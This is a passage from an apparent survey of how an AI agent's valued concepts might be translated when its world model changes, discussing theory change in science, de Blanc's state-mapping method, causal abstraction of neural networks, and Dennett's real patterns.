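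1. The two theories share a vocabulary for describing experiments and their results, and the experiments fall into at least two kinds of circumstances, *A*₁ to *A*ₙ.
2. According to the old theory, φ has an observable sign *R*ᵢ in each kind of circumstance. In symbols, *A*ᵢ(*x*) → (φ(*x*) ↔ *R*ᵢ(*x*)).
3. The new theory yields the same predictions from one kind of circumstance to another, and does so by means of its own theoretical terms.
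4. In neither theory does the hidden nature of a substance determine what experimenters do with it.

The conclusion is that the new theory contains an expression φ* that applies to the same things as φ in all these circumstances:

*A*(*x*) → (φ(*x*) ↔ φ*(*x*)).

Schurz's derivation relies mainly on the second condition. A chemist cannot predict how a metal will behave in acid just from seeing it turn to powder when roasted. A phlogiston theorist could, by inferring from the roasting that the metal was rich in phlogiston and would therefore form a salt in acid. If the new theory supports the same prediction, it must contain some description of the metal that connects the two experiments. Schurz proves that such descriptions combine into a single φ*. The derivation uses only the links in the second condition, so it holds even if the rest of the old theory contradicts the new one.

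For "rich in phlogiston", φ* is "electropositive" (inclined to give up electrons), and for "loses phlogiston", it is "gives electrons to a bonding partner". "Phlogiston" itself has no counterpart, because the evidence never determined what it applied to. After the change of theory, an agent that wanted a store of phlogiston-rich materials could go on collecting metals, but one that wanted a jar of pure phlogiston would have to abandon that goal. According to Schurz, this is because the old chemists were right about the outer structure of phlogiston-richness (its relations to what they observed) but wrong about its inner structure (the substance they thought it consisted of).

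He also matches the amount of caloric in a substance with the average kinetic energy of its molecules. Their total kinetic energy seems a better match when samples differ in size, since a bath of warm water holds more heat than a cup of the same water.

The theorem does not apply to an expression with only one observable sign. Aristotle's physics, for example, had a separate cause for each kind of motion, and Schurz finds no counterparts for these causes in Newton's. The theorem also rightly excludes ghosts posited to explain noises, since one can explain any noise by a ghost that wanted to make it, and such an explanation predicts nothing else. A more serious limit is that φ and φ* need to agree only in the circumstances *A*. The new theory may contain two expressions that agree there but differ elsewhere, as the two relativistic counterparts of Newtonian mass do. The theorem then gives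 no reason to prefer either, so it is little help with novel cases.

### Staying within the range of the evidence

Schurz compares an old theory with a successor that is already known, but an agent's builders would like to know in advance which of the agent's terms are likely to survive. Rivat (2025), in *How Theoretical Terms Effectively Refer*, proposes that a term can refer only to something specifiable within the range of conditions where its theory predicts accurately. Within that range, the thing must be a cause of the phenomena the term was meant to explain, and it must fit the theory's central description of that cause. Descriptions that go beyond the range do not affect what the term refers to.

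Rivat's main example is the atomic nucleus. In the early 1910s Ernest Rutherford and his colleagues fired positively charged particles at thin metal foils, and some bounced back. Rutherford concluded that each atom has a small, massive, charged centre. The energy of the particles limited how fine a structure the experiment could reveal, so on Rivat's account "nucleus" referred to a compact, massive charge. Rutherford's model also treated the nucleus as a point, but the experiment could not establish that detail, and "nucleus" still referred to something real after the discovery of protons and neutrons.

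The proposal also deals with theories that seem to contradict each other. Galileo took heaviness to be a quality inside a falling body, while Newton explained the fall by a force between the body and the Earth. If *M* and *R* are the Earth's mass and radius and *G* is the gravitational constant, Newton's theory gives the acceleration at height *z* as

*g*(*z*) = *GM* / (*R* + *z*)².

At a height of 100 metres, *g* is about 0.003 per cent less than at the ground. Someone who drops things from towers can ignore the Earth and treat *g* as a fixed property of the falling body, and Rivat finds it plausible that Galileo's "heaviness" refers to this property. At 400 kilometres, the difference is about 11 per cent, and Galileo's description no longer works.

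Physicists can sometimes estimate the range of a theory before they have a better one. They add correction terms to Newton's law,

*F* = −(*GMm* / *r*²) · (1 + *b*₁(*r*₀/*r*) + *b*₂(*r*₀/*r*)² + …),

where *m* is the mass of the falling body, *r* is its distance from the Earth's centre, and *r*₀ is the distance at which the law breaks down. The coefficients *b*₁, *b*₂ and so on stand for the effects of unknown physics. When *r* is much larger than *r*₀, the corrections are tiny whatever the unknown physics turns out to be. General relativity later put *r*₀ for the Earth at about 9 millimetres, so if *b*₁ is close to 1, the first correction at the Earth's surface is about one part in a billion. Rivat concludes that there is good reason to expect "gravitational force", understood as a relation between distant bodies, to keep its reference when the theory changes.

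Rivat's verdict on phlogiston is close to Schurz's. The chemists had good evidence that something passed between a burning material and its surroundings, so they could have referred to it as a "principle of inflammability" if they had left open which way it went. "Phlogiston" failed to refer because they added details they could not test independently, such as the claim that it was lighter than air. Builders could apply this advice by defining an agent's goal only in terms of what they have tested. But Rivat admits that a theory's range is harder to define outside physics. The proposal also makes reference safer by leaving out the conditions in which an agent would most need guidance.

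### Newman's objection

Lewis's method replaces some terms with variables and keeps the rest. If one replaces all of them, only a pattern of relations is left. Bertrand Russell had proposed that this pattern is all that science can tell us about the unobserved causes of our experience, and in 1928 the mathematician Max Newman showed why it is too little. His argument goes as follows:

1. Suppose a theory describes the unobserved world by its structure alone. It implies that there are certain things, and that some relation connects them in a certain pattern.
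2. In logic, any set of ordered pairs counts as a relation, whether or not the pairs have anything in common.
3. Given any collection with the right number of members, one can assign each member a place in the pattern and pair the members accordingly.
4. The resulting set of pairs is a relation with the required pattern.
5. The theory is therefore true of every collection of the right size, and it tells us nothing about the unobserved world except how many things it contains.

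For example, suppose a theory is that one thing heats a second, which heats a third. Without the word "heats", it implies only that some relation links three things in a chain. The relation consisting of the pairs (spoon, moon) and (moon, shoe) links a spoon, the moon and a shoe in this way. These three objects can form a chain in six orders, so six different relations fit. For a chain of ten objects, the number is 3,628,800. *Reference and Reinterpretation* (Kulic, 2007) describes the unwanted consequence that scientific theories are no longer empirical.

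Lewis's method escapes the objection as long as the old terms keep their meanings. In the theory of heat, a realiser must pass from one body to another, and an arbitrary set of pairs does not. Lewis gives a similar reply to John Winnie, who proved in 1967 that no theory has a unique realisation. Winnie's proof lets old terms such as "bigger than" change their meaning when they apply to theoretical entities, and Lewis sees no reason to permit that. But an agent that replaces its whole model may have few old terms left. The diamond agent loses its concepts of carbon, atom and bond together. If only its camera readings keep their meaning, a match has to get the readings right but can otherwise be almost as arbitrary as the spoon and the moon. A similar result threatens attempts to match whole causal models when the mapping between them can be arbitrary.

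One could require the relations in the pattern to be causal. Putnam, who revived Newman's objection in a more general form, replied that "causes" is one more word that someone could reinterpret. Kulic sides with those who think that causal connections themselves fix what our words refer to, whatever theory we hold about those connections. This position is reasonable for a speaker in contact with the world, but harder to apply to an agent that has to look for the causal connections in its new model.

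Lewis gave a different answer in the 1980s, based on his view that some properties and relations are more natural than others. The mass and charge of particles are perfectly natural, and other properties are less natural the longer their definitions in terms of these. A term refers to the candidate that best combines fit and naturalness. The relation between the spoon, the moon and the shoe fits the pattern but can be defined only by listing its pairs, so a relation such as the transfer of energy is a better candidate. Lewis's answer also excludes "diamond if examined before *t*, and glass otherwise".

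Critics complain that this only moves the problem to the ranking of properties. The length of a definition depends on the words one starts with, as "grue" and "bleen" showed. Lewis would start with the properties that really are fundamental, but an agent can start only with those that its current model treats as fundamental, and these may change again. Lewis also never says how much naturalness is needed to make up for a given lack of fit. This matters because many of the things people value are not natural by the standards of physics or biology. If naturalness were given enough weight, an agent that valued fish in the everyday sense would have to adopt the biologists' concept, which leaves out whales.

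## Same causal role: matching how two models behave

Lewis's method needs a theory written in sentences, with a word for each thing the theory describes. An agent's world model may be only a program or a table of probabilities, with nothing labelled "heat" or "diamond". Its builders can still compare how two models behave. A state in the new model plays the same causal role as a state in the old one if the same actions lead to the same results from both. De Blanc turned this idea into a procedure in his paper on ontological crises.

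### A map from new states to old

De Blanc considers models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent sends out a motor symbol (its action), the world moves to another state, and the agent receives a sensor symbol. Two kinds of table describe such a model completely:

- For each action *x*, a transition matrix *T*ˣ has one column for each present state, which lists the probabilities of the next states.
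- An output matrix *A* has one column for each state, which lists the probabilities of the sensor symbols in that state.

Let the subscript 0 mark the old model and 1 the new one. The method looks for a map φ from new states to old states. The map is stochastic, which means that it gives each new state a probability distribution over old states, so a new state can correspond partly to one old state and partly to another. The utility of a new state *s* is then an average of old utilities:

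*U*₁(*s*) = Σᵢ φ(*i* | *s*) · *U*₀(*i*).

In de Blanc's terms, the new utility function is *U*₀ composed with φ. The same formula translates a concept such as diamond if we replace *U*₀ with a function that is 1 for old states containing diamond and 0 for the rest. The average is then the degree to which a new state counts as containing diamond.

De Blanc wants φ to meet three conditions. First, φ should depend only on the structure of the models, not on the names of their states. Second, if the models are isomorphic, differing only in those names, φ should be an isomorphism, which pairs the states one to one. Third, if the models are nearly isomorphic, φ should nearly be an isomorphism. He expects the third condition to matter in practice, because two models of the same reality should resemble each other.

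Since an isomorphism can be reversed, the method also looks for a return map ψ from old states to new. (De Blanc writes it as φ⁻¹, although it need not be an exact inverse.) With both maps, each model should be able to simulate the other, a relation that computer scientists call bisimulation. To predict what action *x* will do in a new state, one can use the new model directly, or translate the state into the old model with φ, apply *T*₀ˣ, and translate the result back with ψ. The two predictions should be as close as possible, and so should the corresponding predictions for old states. The models should also predict similar sensor readings, so *A*₀φ should be close to *A*₁, and *A*₁ψ close to *A*₀.

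De Blanc measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a true distribution *p* and an approximation *q*, this is Σ *p* log(*p*/*q*), which is zero when the two are equal and infinite when *q* rules out something that *p* allows. Let *D*(*P* ‖ *Q*) be the sum of the divergences between the columns of two matrices. The method chooses φ and ψ to minimise

Σₓ *D*(*T*₁ˣ ‖ ψ*T*₀ˣφ) + *D*(*A*₁ ‖ *A*₀φ) + Σₓ *D*(*T*₀ˣ ‖ φ*T*₁ˣψ) + *D*(*A*₀ ‖ *A*₁ψ).

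(The formula printed in the paper has an extra map in each sensor term, which makes the matrices the wrong sizes to multiply. This version follows his description in words.)

### The corridor with an extra square

In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right, and it stays where it is if it tries to go past an end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It wants to stand at the right end, so that square has utility 1 and the others have 0. Then it discovers that the corridor has five squares.

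No map can match these models exactly, because getting from one end to the other takes three moves in the old model and four in the new one. De Blanc used a hill-climbing program, which starts from random maps and keeps making small improvements. It found several solutions that no small change would improve, and the best of ten runs gave the map below. The last column shows the same map's result for an agent that wanted to stand on the third old square.

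| New square | Old square under φ | Utility if the goal is the right end | Utility if the goal is old square 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 (probability 0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 | 0.496 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The agent therefore goes to the right end of the longer corridor. De Blanc thinks this is the most plausible answer, though he concedes that someone could make a strained case for stopping one step short, because the corridor is longer than expected.

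The match is poorer in the middle. Suppose the agent moves right from new square 3. The new model predicts new square 4 with certainty. On the route through the old model, φ puts the agent on old square 2 or 3, and the move takes it to old square 3 or 4. The return map sends old square 4 to new square 5, the right end, and old square 3 to new square 4 with probability 0.715. The old model therefore gives new square 4 a probability of only about 36 per cent, and new square 5 about 50 per cent. Translating new square 3 into the old model and back recovers it with a probability of only 0.276, so De Blanc's remark that such a round trip nearly recovers the original state is true at the ends but not here.

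For an agent that wanted old square 3, the new middle square is worth about half as much as its neighbour. This is a reasonable measure of similarity, but it does not settle whether the middle square is the place the agent valued. Like any search for the best fit, the method also returns a map even when the valued concept has no counterpart. A large remaining divergence could be a warning sign, but de Blanc does not suggest how large.

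### What keeps left and right apart

A corridor is symmetric, so φ could match the new left end with the old right end, and so on along the corridor, and still preserve which squares are next to each other. But the agent would then walk to the wrong end.

The method avoids this because de Blanc treats the motor and sensor symbols as fixed by the agent's body. It compares the action "left" in one model with "left" in the other, and matches sensor readings the same way. Under the mirrored map, the old model would predict the reading "right end" at the new left end and rule out the reading the agent actually gets, so the divergence would be infinite. If the symbols could also be swapped, the mirrored map would score as well as the correct one. The fixed symbols prevent this, just as the old terms in Lewis's method block Newman's objection. De Blanc leaves open what to do when someone replaces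 the agent's sensors or motors.

Fixed symbols cannot distinguish two states that behave identically, such as the sealed vault with diamond in it and the same vault with glass. If both models have just these two states, and no action affects the vault, every term in the sum is zero whether the map pairs diamond with diamond or with glass, though the second map would reverse the agent's preferences. A map that splits each state evenly between the two scores worse. The method can therefore establish that there are two states, but not which is which.

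If the models also include the earlier step in which the agent looked at a stone and sealed it in the vault, a diamond in the vault follows from a stone that looked like diamond, so the swapped map would predict the wrong result of sealing the vault. Two states remain interchangeable only if neither their causes nor their effects distinguish them.

### Objections to the method

Readers of the paper have objected that an agent rarely needs to search for φ, because the discoveries that lead it to a new model usually show how the models are related. Special relativity, for instance, came with rules for combining velocities and calculating the effect of an acceleration. The objection seems right for theories that people work out on paper, but a learned model may predict better than its predecessor without any account of how the two are related.

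Another objection is that composing *U*₀ with φ can give a utility function that is too coarse. Suppose an agent wants to get as far as possible along a line of five positions, and the line turns out to have fifty. If φ maps each block of ten new positions to one old position, nine of every ten steps add no utility and the tenth adds a full unit. The agent would presumably prefer steady progress. The proposed remedy is to consider every utility function whose average over each block equals the old value, and to choose among them by preferring smooth, symmetrical or simple ones. The old utility function does not contain this preference, so the builders have to supply it.

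Because φ is stochastic, it may smooth the steps by itself. In the corridor, old utilities of 1, 2, 3 and 4 would then become 1, 2, 2.5, 3 and 4. But the method does not guarantee a smooth result, because the quantity that de Blanc minimises does not depend on utility.

Critics have also considered what happens if the translation goes wrong. A badly scrambled utility function might make the agent behave so strangely that people would notice, but a slightly distorted one could do great harm before anyone detected the error.

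De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. He also leaves open how to handle continuous models and models whose time steps differ in length. These limits are serious for the diamond agent because its nuclear model is far more detailed than its atomic one.

### Intervening and translating

Research on causal models offers a test designed for two levels of detail. A causal model consists of variables, each with an equation that gives its value in terms of the others. An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value and ignores its equation, while the other equations still hold. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, explain the test, which Paul Rubenstein and colleagues had proposed a year earlier, as a comparison of two routes. One can intervene in the detailed model, work out the result and translate it into the coarse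 model. One can also translate the intervention first and carry it out in the coarse model. The coarse model is faithful if both routes always lead to the same place:

τ(*L* after *i*) = *H* after ω(*i*), for every allowed intervention *i*.

Here *L* is the detailed model, *H* is the coarse one, τ translates states, and ω translates interventions. When an agent changes its model, *L* is usually the new model and *H* is the old one.

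Suppose that in the old model, a metal bar contains some amount of heat, and each unit of heat melts one gram of ice. The new model has two variables, the energies of the left and right halves of the bar, and each unit of energy melts one gram. To translate from the new model to the old one, we add the two energies. If we set the energies to 3 and 5, the new model predicts 8 grams of melted ice. If we translate first, we set the heat to 8, and the old model also predicts 8 grams. The predictions match for any pair of energies, so the sum of the energies plays the role of heat.

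Now suppose only the left half touches the ice. Energies of 3 and 5 melt 3 grams, while energies of 5 and 3 melt 5 grams. Both pairs translate to 8 units of heat, so the old model must be wrong about at least one of them, and the sum no longer plays the role of heat.

Some interventions on one model have no clear translation in the other. Beckers and Halpern describe an election with 99 voters in three groups of 33 and a campaign that can run two advertisements. The coarse model records only each group's total and the winner. Running an advertisement means the same thing in both models, but it is unclear what changing one person's vote would mean in the coarse model. The result of the test therefore depends on which interventions it includes.

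With a poor choice, unrelated models can pass. Imagine one model in which a switch controls a lamp and another in which the two are independent. In the first, the only allowed interventions set the switch. In the second, they set the switch and the lamp together, both on or both off. If ω pairs these interventions, each model counts as an abstraction of the other, even though the switch affects the lamp in only one of them. Beckers and Halpern's solution is to derive ω from τ, so that nobody can choose it separately to hide a difference. In the strictest version of their test, called constructive abstraction, every intervention in the coarse model must have a counterpart, and each coarse variable must correspond to its own group of detailed variables, with no overlap between groups. (A looser requirement, that the translation preserve only the agent's choices, belongs with the decision role.)

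The groups identify a candidate. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that exact agreement between two models under interventions does not necessarily show where the detailed model represents each coarse variable. In the bar example, the candidate for heat is the pair of energies together with the rule for adding them. Old theories are seldom exactly right, and *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) extends the approach to coarse models that are only roughly faithful. This extension makes the approach more widely applicable but raises Lewis's problem of how near is near enough.

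### Concepts spread across many variables

Researchers now use causal abstraction mainly to study neural networks, which compute with layers of numbers called neurons. They want to know whether a network follows some simple algorithm, and so whether it contains the algorithm's variables. The same question would arise for an agent whose new world model was a neural network.

One difficulty is that a concept may not have neurons of its own. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that stores two inputs, each 0 or 1, on axes tilted by 20 degrees. The first input adds about 0.94 to one stored number and subtracts about 0.34 from the other, so neither number records that input alone. Rotating the axes back by 20 degrees separates the inputs. Geiger and colleagues therefore allow a reversible translation of the detailed model before its variables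 are grouped.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, discuss a network that receives two pairs of pictures and has to answer yes if both pairs match or if neither does. The obvious algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the results. To find out whether the network works this way, researchers run it on one set of pictures and replace some of its internal values with values from a run on other pictures. If those values record whether the second pair matches, the network should give the same answer the algorithm would give after the same swap. No group of neurons in the trained network passed this test, but variables found by rotating the neurons' values did.

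More complicated translations can identify variables that a model doesn't seem to contain. Geiger and colleagues imagine a circuit that works out whether the first pair of pictures match, then computes the final answer directly from all four pictures, with no separate step for the second pair. But the second pair match exactly when the result for the first pair agrees with the final answer, so a translation can construct the missing variable from those two values.

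### When any network matches any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no limit on the translation, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that performs the task. The theorem concerns interventions that copy internal values from other runs, and it makes five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be listed, as sentences can.
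2. Different inputs always produce different internal states in every layer.
3. Every layer can be put into a state that leads to any given output.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the steps of the algorithm in order.
5. The network gives the right answers.

The second assumption lets a sufficiently complicated translation identify the input from the internal state and compute whatever the algorithm would compute from that input. The third lets it turn an altered value into an internal state that produces the algorithm's answer. The translation can therefore perform the algorithm's computation regardless of what the network computes.

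Unlike the theorem, the experiments also covered networks that could not do the task. Language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The algorithm identifies the order of the names and then picks the person who receives the gift. With flexible translations, even models whose parameters were still random matched the algorithm perfectly. In a version of the picture-pairs task that used lists of numbers, an untrained network matched the algorithm more than 80 per cent of the time.

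When an agent changes its world model, the corresponding danger is that the translation contains the old model. An agent that used to believe in caloric could calculate what the caloric theory would have inferred from the temperatures its new model predicts, and label the result "caloric". The label would behave as the old theory required, but only because the translation used the old theory to calculate it. De Blanc's return map gives some protection because it has to recover the new model's states from the old ones, which it will do badly if the translation discards most of the new model.

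### Restricting the translation

Researchers usually allow only linear translations, such as rotations, which can combine a network's values but cannot carry out a long computation on them. In the experiment with names, linear translations came close to a perfect match only after the largest model had been fully trained. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) allows only linear maps that cannot lengthen any vector. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) uses a linear translation between the features in an AI's model and the features a human evaluator thinks in. If the translation also fits what the human believes on seeing each observation, the AI's features can express anything the human might value.

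Linear translations can miss concepts that are present, because some networks store information nonlinearly. Geiger and colleagues cite small networks that learned to repeat a sequence of symbols and recorded each symbol's position by the size of a signal. Linear translations can also find concepts that a network does not use, as Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) showed in *Parasite Features*. They imagine adding a neuron to a language model that affects nothing else and has a value of −1 if a sentence is about a man and 1 if it is about a woman. Another value in the model is −0.5 for a singular subject, which leads to "is", and 0.5 for a plural one, which leads to "are". A rotation by 45 degrees mixes the two values. If we copy one of the mixed values from "The woman next to the counter" into "The man next to the counter", the number value rises from −0.5 to 0.5 and the verb changes to "are".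 Gender then appears to control the verb, although it has no effect in the original model. The researchers found features of this kind in trained models, both for grammatical agreement and for two-digit addition, using translations only slightly more flexible than rotations. They conclude that a match under intervention is necessary but not sufficient.

Geiger and colleagues prefer to keep the permissive definition and set a stricter standard for a good explanation. They accept that the network implements the algorithm even when the translation is contrived, because the translation still lets someone control the network as the algorithm describes. But a good explanation should also predict what happens in new cases. If a child who compares shapes and faces uses the obvious algorithm, she should succeed with arrows too, provided she can tell up from down. The experiment with names supports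 this test. Flexible translations worked on new sentences but failed when the sentences contained names not in the training set.

This test is harder to apply to a concept that an agent values. Researchers can run a network on new inputs and see what it does, but the diamond agent's old model doesn't cover carbon-14 crystals, so there is no result to compare a translation against. The agent's builders can fit the translation to some of the situations that the old model describes and test it on the rest. This would reveal a translation that worked only on the examples it was fitted to, but two translations that passed could still classify a carbon-14 crystal differently.

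The builders could also penalise complicated translations, but they would then have to decide how much accuracy to give up for simplicity. Sutter, Minder and colleagues found no principled way to decide this. Earlier researchers faced the same problem when reading information out of networks. They proposed several measures of complexity, including the length of the shortest description, but did not settle on one.

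## Same compression of the data

The same-compression criterion starts from the agent's record of its observations, such as its camera footage, which both models have to account for. Matching the models by their behaviour requires a translation between them, and a flexible enough translation can make almost anything match. Suppose the old model could describe the record more briefly by using the concept of diamond. For example, a stone that scratched glass on Monday also scratched it on Tuesday, so a model that classifies the stone as diamond need not store each scratch as a separate fact. A concept in the new model is the same concept if it captures the same regularity, and so shortens the description of the record in the same way.

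The idea of judging concepts by compression comes from *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991), which examines whether beliefs are real. Dennett argues that a pattern is real if it allows a shorter description of the data. The criterion needs a further claim, that two patterns are the same if they shorten the description in the same way. Dennett does not argue for this claim, but one of his own examples is a good test of it.

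### Dots, gliders and beliefs

Dennett printed six images, each with ten rows of ninety dots. The same program produced all of them by alternating ten black dots with ten white dots, which makes five black squares, while random noise altered some of the dots. In one image the squares are almost perfect. Two others have 25 per cent noise, and one has so much noise that nobody could tell it from a random scatter.

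Such an image can be sent as a bit map, which lists the colour of every dot. This takes 900 bits and works for any image. A shorter message for the cleanest image gives the rule and then the exceptions: "ten black, ten white, and so on, except for dots 57, 88, …". Numbering one dot out of 900 takes ten bits, so nine exceptions would take 90 bits, plus a little for the rule. If a quarter of the dots were exceptions, numbering them one by one would take 2,250 bits, but a code that assigns one number to each possible set of 225 dots would take only about 725. If each dot is as likely to be wrong as right, the rule saves nothing on average.

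On Dennett's definition, data contain a pattern if some description of them is shorter than the bit map, whether or not anyone can think of that description. Creatures with different senses might notice patterns that we miss. But the noisiest image does not contain the squares, even though the same program printed it and the other images.

Dennett's next example is John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. At every tick, a cell with exactly two of its eight neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three on becomes or stays on, and any other cell becomes or stays off. Five on cells in the right arrangement form a "glider", which regains its shape every four ticks, one cell further along a diagonal. The cells themselves don't move, and the rule is defined without reference to gliders, but an observer who knows about gliders can predict much of what will happen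 without recalculating every cell. The prediction fails if the glider hits something.

A large enough grid can contain a chess-playing computer built from gliders and similar objects. William Poundstone estimated that a self-reproducing machine with such a computer inside would need about ten trillion cells. An observer who realised that the computer was playing chess could often predict the cells' future just by looking for a good move.

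Dennett thinks that beliefs and desires are patterns of this kind in behaviour. If someone throws a brick at a man, we can predict that he will duck because we know that he sees it and does not want to be hit. Trying to predict this by tracing the light to his eye and the signals through his nerves would be hopeless. The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that beliefs are real only if the same pattern also appears in the structure of the brain, but Dennett requires only that we can predict behaviour well by attributing beliefs. On his view, an agent that wanted people to have true beliefs could keep its goal even if neuroscientists found nothing in the brain that corresponded to any individual belief.

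### What exists at each scale

In their 2007 book *Every Thing Must Go*, James Ladyman and Don Ross extended this account from minds to everything science describes. Ladyman summarises the view in *Patterns All The Way Up* as "to be is to be a real pattern". A real pattern here is something indispensable to generalisations that predict and explain what happens, including in cases nobody has observed yet.

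What exists then depends on the scale of the description. A container with 10²³ molecules holds a gas with a pressure and a temperature. A few molecules in a vast space are not a gas, although the molecules are still there. Astrophysicists, who describe much larger regions, study gases less dense than the best laboratory vacuum.

This view is encouraging for the diamond agent. Carbon is not a basic object in its new model, but Ladyman and Ross do not require real things to be basic. It is enough that, at the scale of chemistry, certain arrangements of nuclei and electrons behave as carbon was supposed to.

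The match may also belong to an unexpected category. Wallace (2024), in *Real Patterns in Physics and Beyond*, points out that the clearest derivations of fluid dynamics from atomic physics identify a fluid with the part of its atoms' distribution that varies most gradually across space, not with the collection of atoms. An agent that valued a fluid would miss this candidate if it searched its new model only for sets of atoms.

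### Two observers of the same data

Dennett notes in passing that the two images with 25 per cent noise differ in many of their dots, so someone who needs an exact copy cannot treat them as the same pattern, but someone who cares only about the squares and the amount of noise can.

He also imagines two people, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next item in the same data series. Jones uses a simple rule, such as the one for the squares, and allows for frequent errors. Brown has found some regularity in what Jones treats as noise, so Brown's rule is more complicated but fails only about 5 per cent of the time. Brown calls Jones's pattern an illusion. Jones replies that he is getting just as rich, because a simple rule lets him make more bets. Dennett holds that both patterns are real.

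If Jones's model is the old one and Brown's is the new one, there is still an obvious match. Brown's rule is Jones's rule with something added, so the part that describes the squares is the old pattern. Some changes in science are like this. Chemists could treat small differences in atomic weight between samples of carbon as unexplained variation. Nuclear physicists explained these differences by isotopes and kept the regularities the chemists had found.

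In a second version of the story, Jones and Brown each attribute beliefs and desires to a woman called Ella. Their interpretations are broadly similar but differ in detail, and neither contains the other. Both men predict her behaviour well over the long run. Each is sometimes right when the other is wrong, and there may be no pattern in these successes that either could use to improve his account. They also disagree about which parts of her behaviour are noise. Dennett concludes that there may be no further fact about which beliefs are really hers.

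Suppose an agent's goal is to give Ella what she wants, and it switches from interpreting her as Jones does to interpreting her as Brown does. Its old and new concepts of what she wants are both real patterns, and they may shorten the record of her behaviour by exactly the same number of bits. But on some days they give opposite answers, so they are not the same concept, and replacing one with the other would change the agent's goal.

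Even identical predictions would not show that two models share a concept. Dennett mentions two people who agree exactly about what a machine will do but disagree about which program it is running, because they count different outputs as errors. He thinks the question of which program it is really running has no answer. An agent trying to correct the machine's errors would intervene at different times depending on whose account it accepted. Researchers studying natural latents look for conditions under which two good models must share a concept, but good compression alone does not guarantee this.

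### Comparing what the patterns carry

The criterion therefore has to compare which information two concepts carry about the data, as well as how much. Suñé and Martínez's *Real patterns and indispensability* provides a way to do this using Kolmogorov complexity, *K*(*S*), the length of the shortest program that outputs a string of symbols *S*. For a million tosses of a fair coin, this is about a million bits, but a very short program can print "01" half a million times. The conditional complexity *K*(*S* | *T*) is the length of the shortest program that outputs *S* given another string *T* as input. The information that a pattern *P* carries about data *D* is the saving, *K*(*D*) − *K*(*D* | *P*).

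Suñé and Martínez wanted to repair Ladyman and Ross's definition of a real pattern, which was meant to exclude redundant patterns. Suppose three random strings of 200 megabytes each are joined, and the data are two copies of the result. The shortest description of the data is about 600 megabytes. Someone who already has the first string needs only another 400 megabytes to reproduce the data, so that string is a real pattern. Adding 200 megabytes of random junk to the string makes it no more informative about the data, but the padded string still passes Ladyman and Ross's test, because nothing shorter than it can reproduce all the data.

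Suñé and Martínez instead call a pattern *Q* dispensable if there is another pattern *P* such that

*K*(*D* | *P*, *Q*) = *K*(*D* | *P*) and *K*(*P*) < *K*(*Q*).

The first condition means that *Q* is no help to someone who already has *P*, and the second means that *P* is simpler. On their definition, a pattern is real if it carries information about some data and is not dispensable for describing that data, which excludes the padded string.

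They do not propose a test of sameness, but one can make such a test by requiring the first condition to hold in both directions:

*K*(*D* | *P*, *Q*) = *K*(*D* | *P*) = *K*(*D* | *Q*).

Two patterns that compress the data in the same way make each other redundant. Jones's rule for the squares adds nothing to Brown's rule, but Brown's adds something to Jones's, so only part of Brown's rule matches. Neither interpretation of Ella makes the other redundant, because someone who knew both could be more confident on the days when they agreed.

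Redundancy in one direction is not enough to make two patterns the same. Petersen's *Multiple Patterns, Multiple Explanations* proposes a measure that runs from 0, when two patterns complement each other perfectly, to 1, when one is redundant given the other. In a record of temperatures, the daily and yearly cycles score about 0, since each describes variation that the other leaves as noise. The yearly cycle scores 1 against a pattern that combines it with long-term warming, although these two patterns are clearly different.

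One weakness of the two-way test is that the padded string and the original both pass it. Similarly, "diamond if examined before *t*, and glass otherwise" carries the same information as "diamond" about everything the agent recorded before *t*. Preferring the simpler pattern can break the tie, since the contrived candidate takes longer to define. This preference also favours "six protons" over "six protons and six or seven neutrons", so a diamond grown from carbon-14 would count as diamond. Agreement on familiar cases could not settle whether it should, and the shorter definition is not necessarily closer to what the agent valued.

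### The choice of data and of language

Dennett treats a simple, large-scale scientific model as a compressed account of a system's detailed behaviour. Tyler Millhouse's *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2022) argues that the practice of data scientists complicates this interpretation and undermines the usual argument for real patterns.

Anyone who compares two concepts by how they compress data has to say which data. Boyle's law, which makes the pressure of a gas inversely proportional to its volume at a fixed temperature, shortens a table of pressure readings, but nobody could recover the positions of 10²³ molecules from the gas's pressure, volume and temperature. Ladyman accepts that scientific patterns lose information in this way.

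The agent's builders could choose its camera record as the data, but this choice also affects the result. Suñé and Martínez point out that any random string is a real pattern in data made up of two copies of it. They therefore want the data to come from genuine investigation of the world, but don't specify what that requires. An agent that chooses where to point its camera partly determines which concepts its record will support.

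Program lengths also depend on the programming language or, in the theory, on the reference machine, an idealised computer that runs the programs. A fixed program can translate one language into another, so a string's complexities in the two languages differ by at most a constant, however long the string is. This constant hardly matters for a record of a billion bits, but it could matter a lot when two candidates differ by only a dozen bits. In that case, a language with a short word for "grue" might reverse their order.

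Millhouse grants that the choice of machine complicates such comparisons but thinks the limit on how much difference it can make is good enough in practice. Suñé and Martínez rely on an argument that any bias is negligible if the machine is small enough. Requiring a small machine excludes one with a large dictionary of odd predicates, but two small machines could still rank closely matched candidates differently.

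*A Simplicity Criterion for Physical Computation* (Millhouse, 2019) uses the description length of the translation itself to decide which computation a physical system performs. An interpretation maps the system's states to the states of an abstract machine, and the machine's inputs to interventions on the system. It must also be correct about what would have happened with other inputs. Among the interpretations that do this, Millhouse prefers the one with the lowest Kolmogorov complexity. The same rule would penalise a translation between world models that had the old model hidden inside it.

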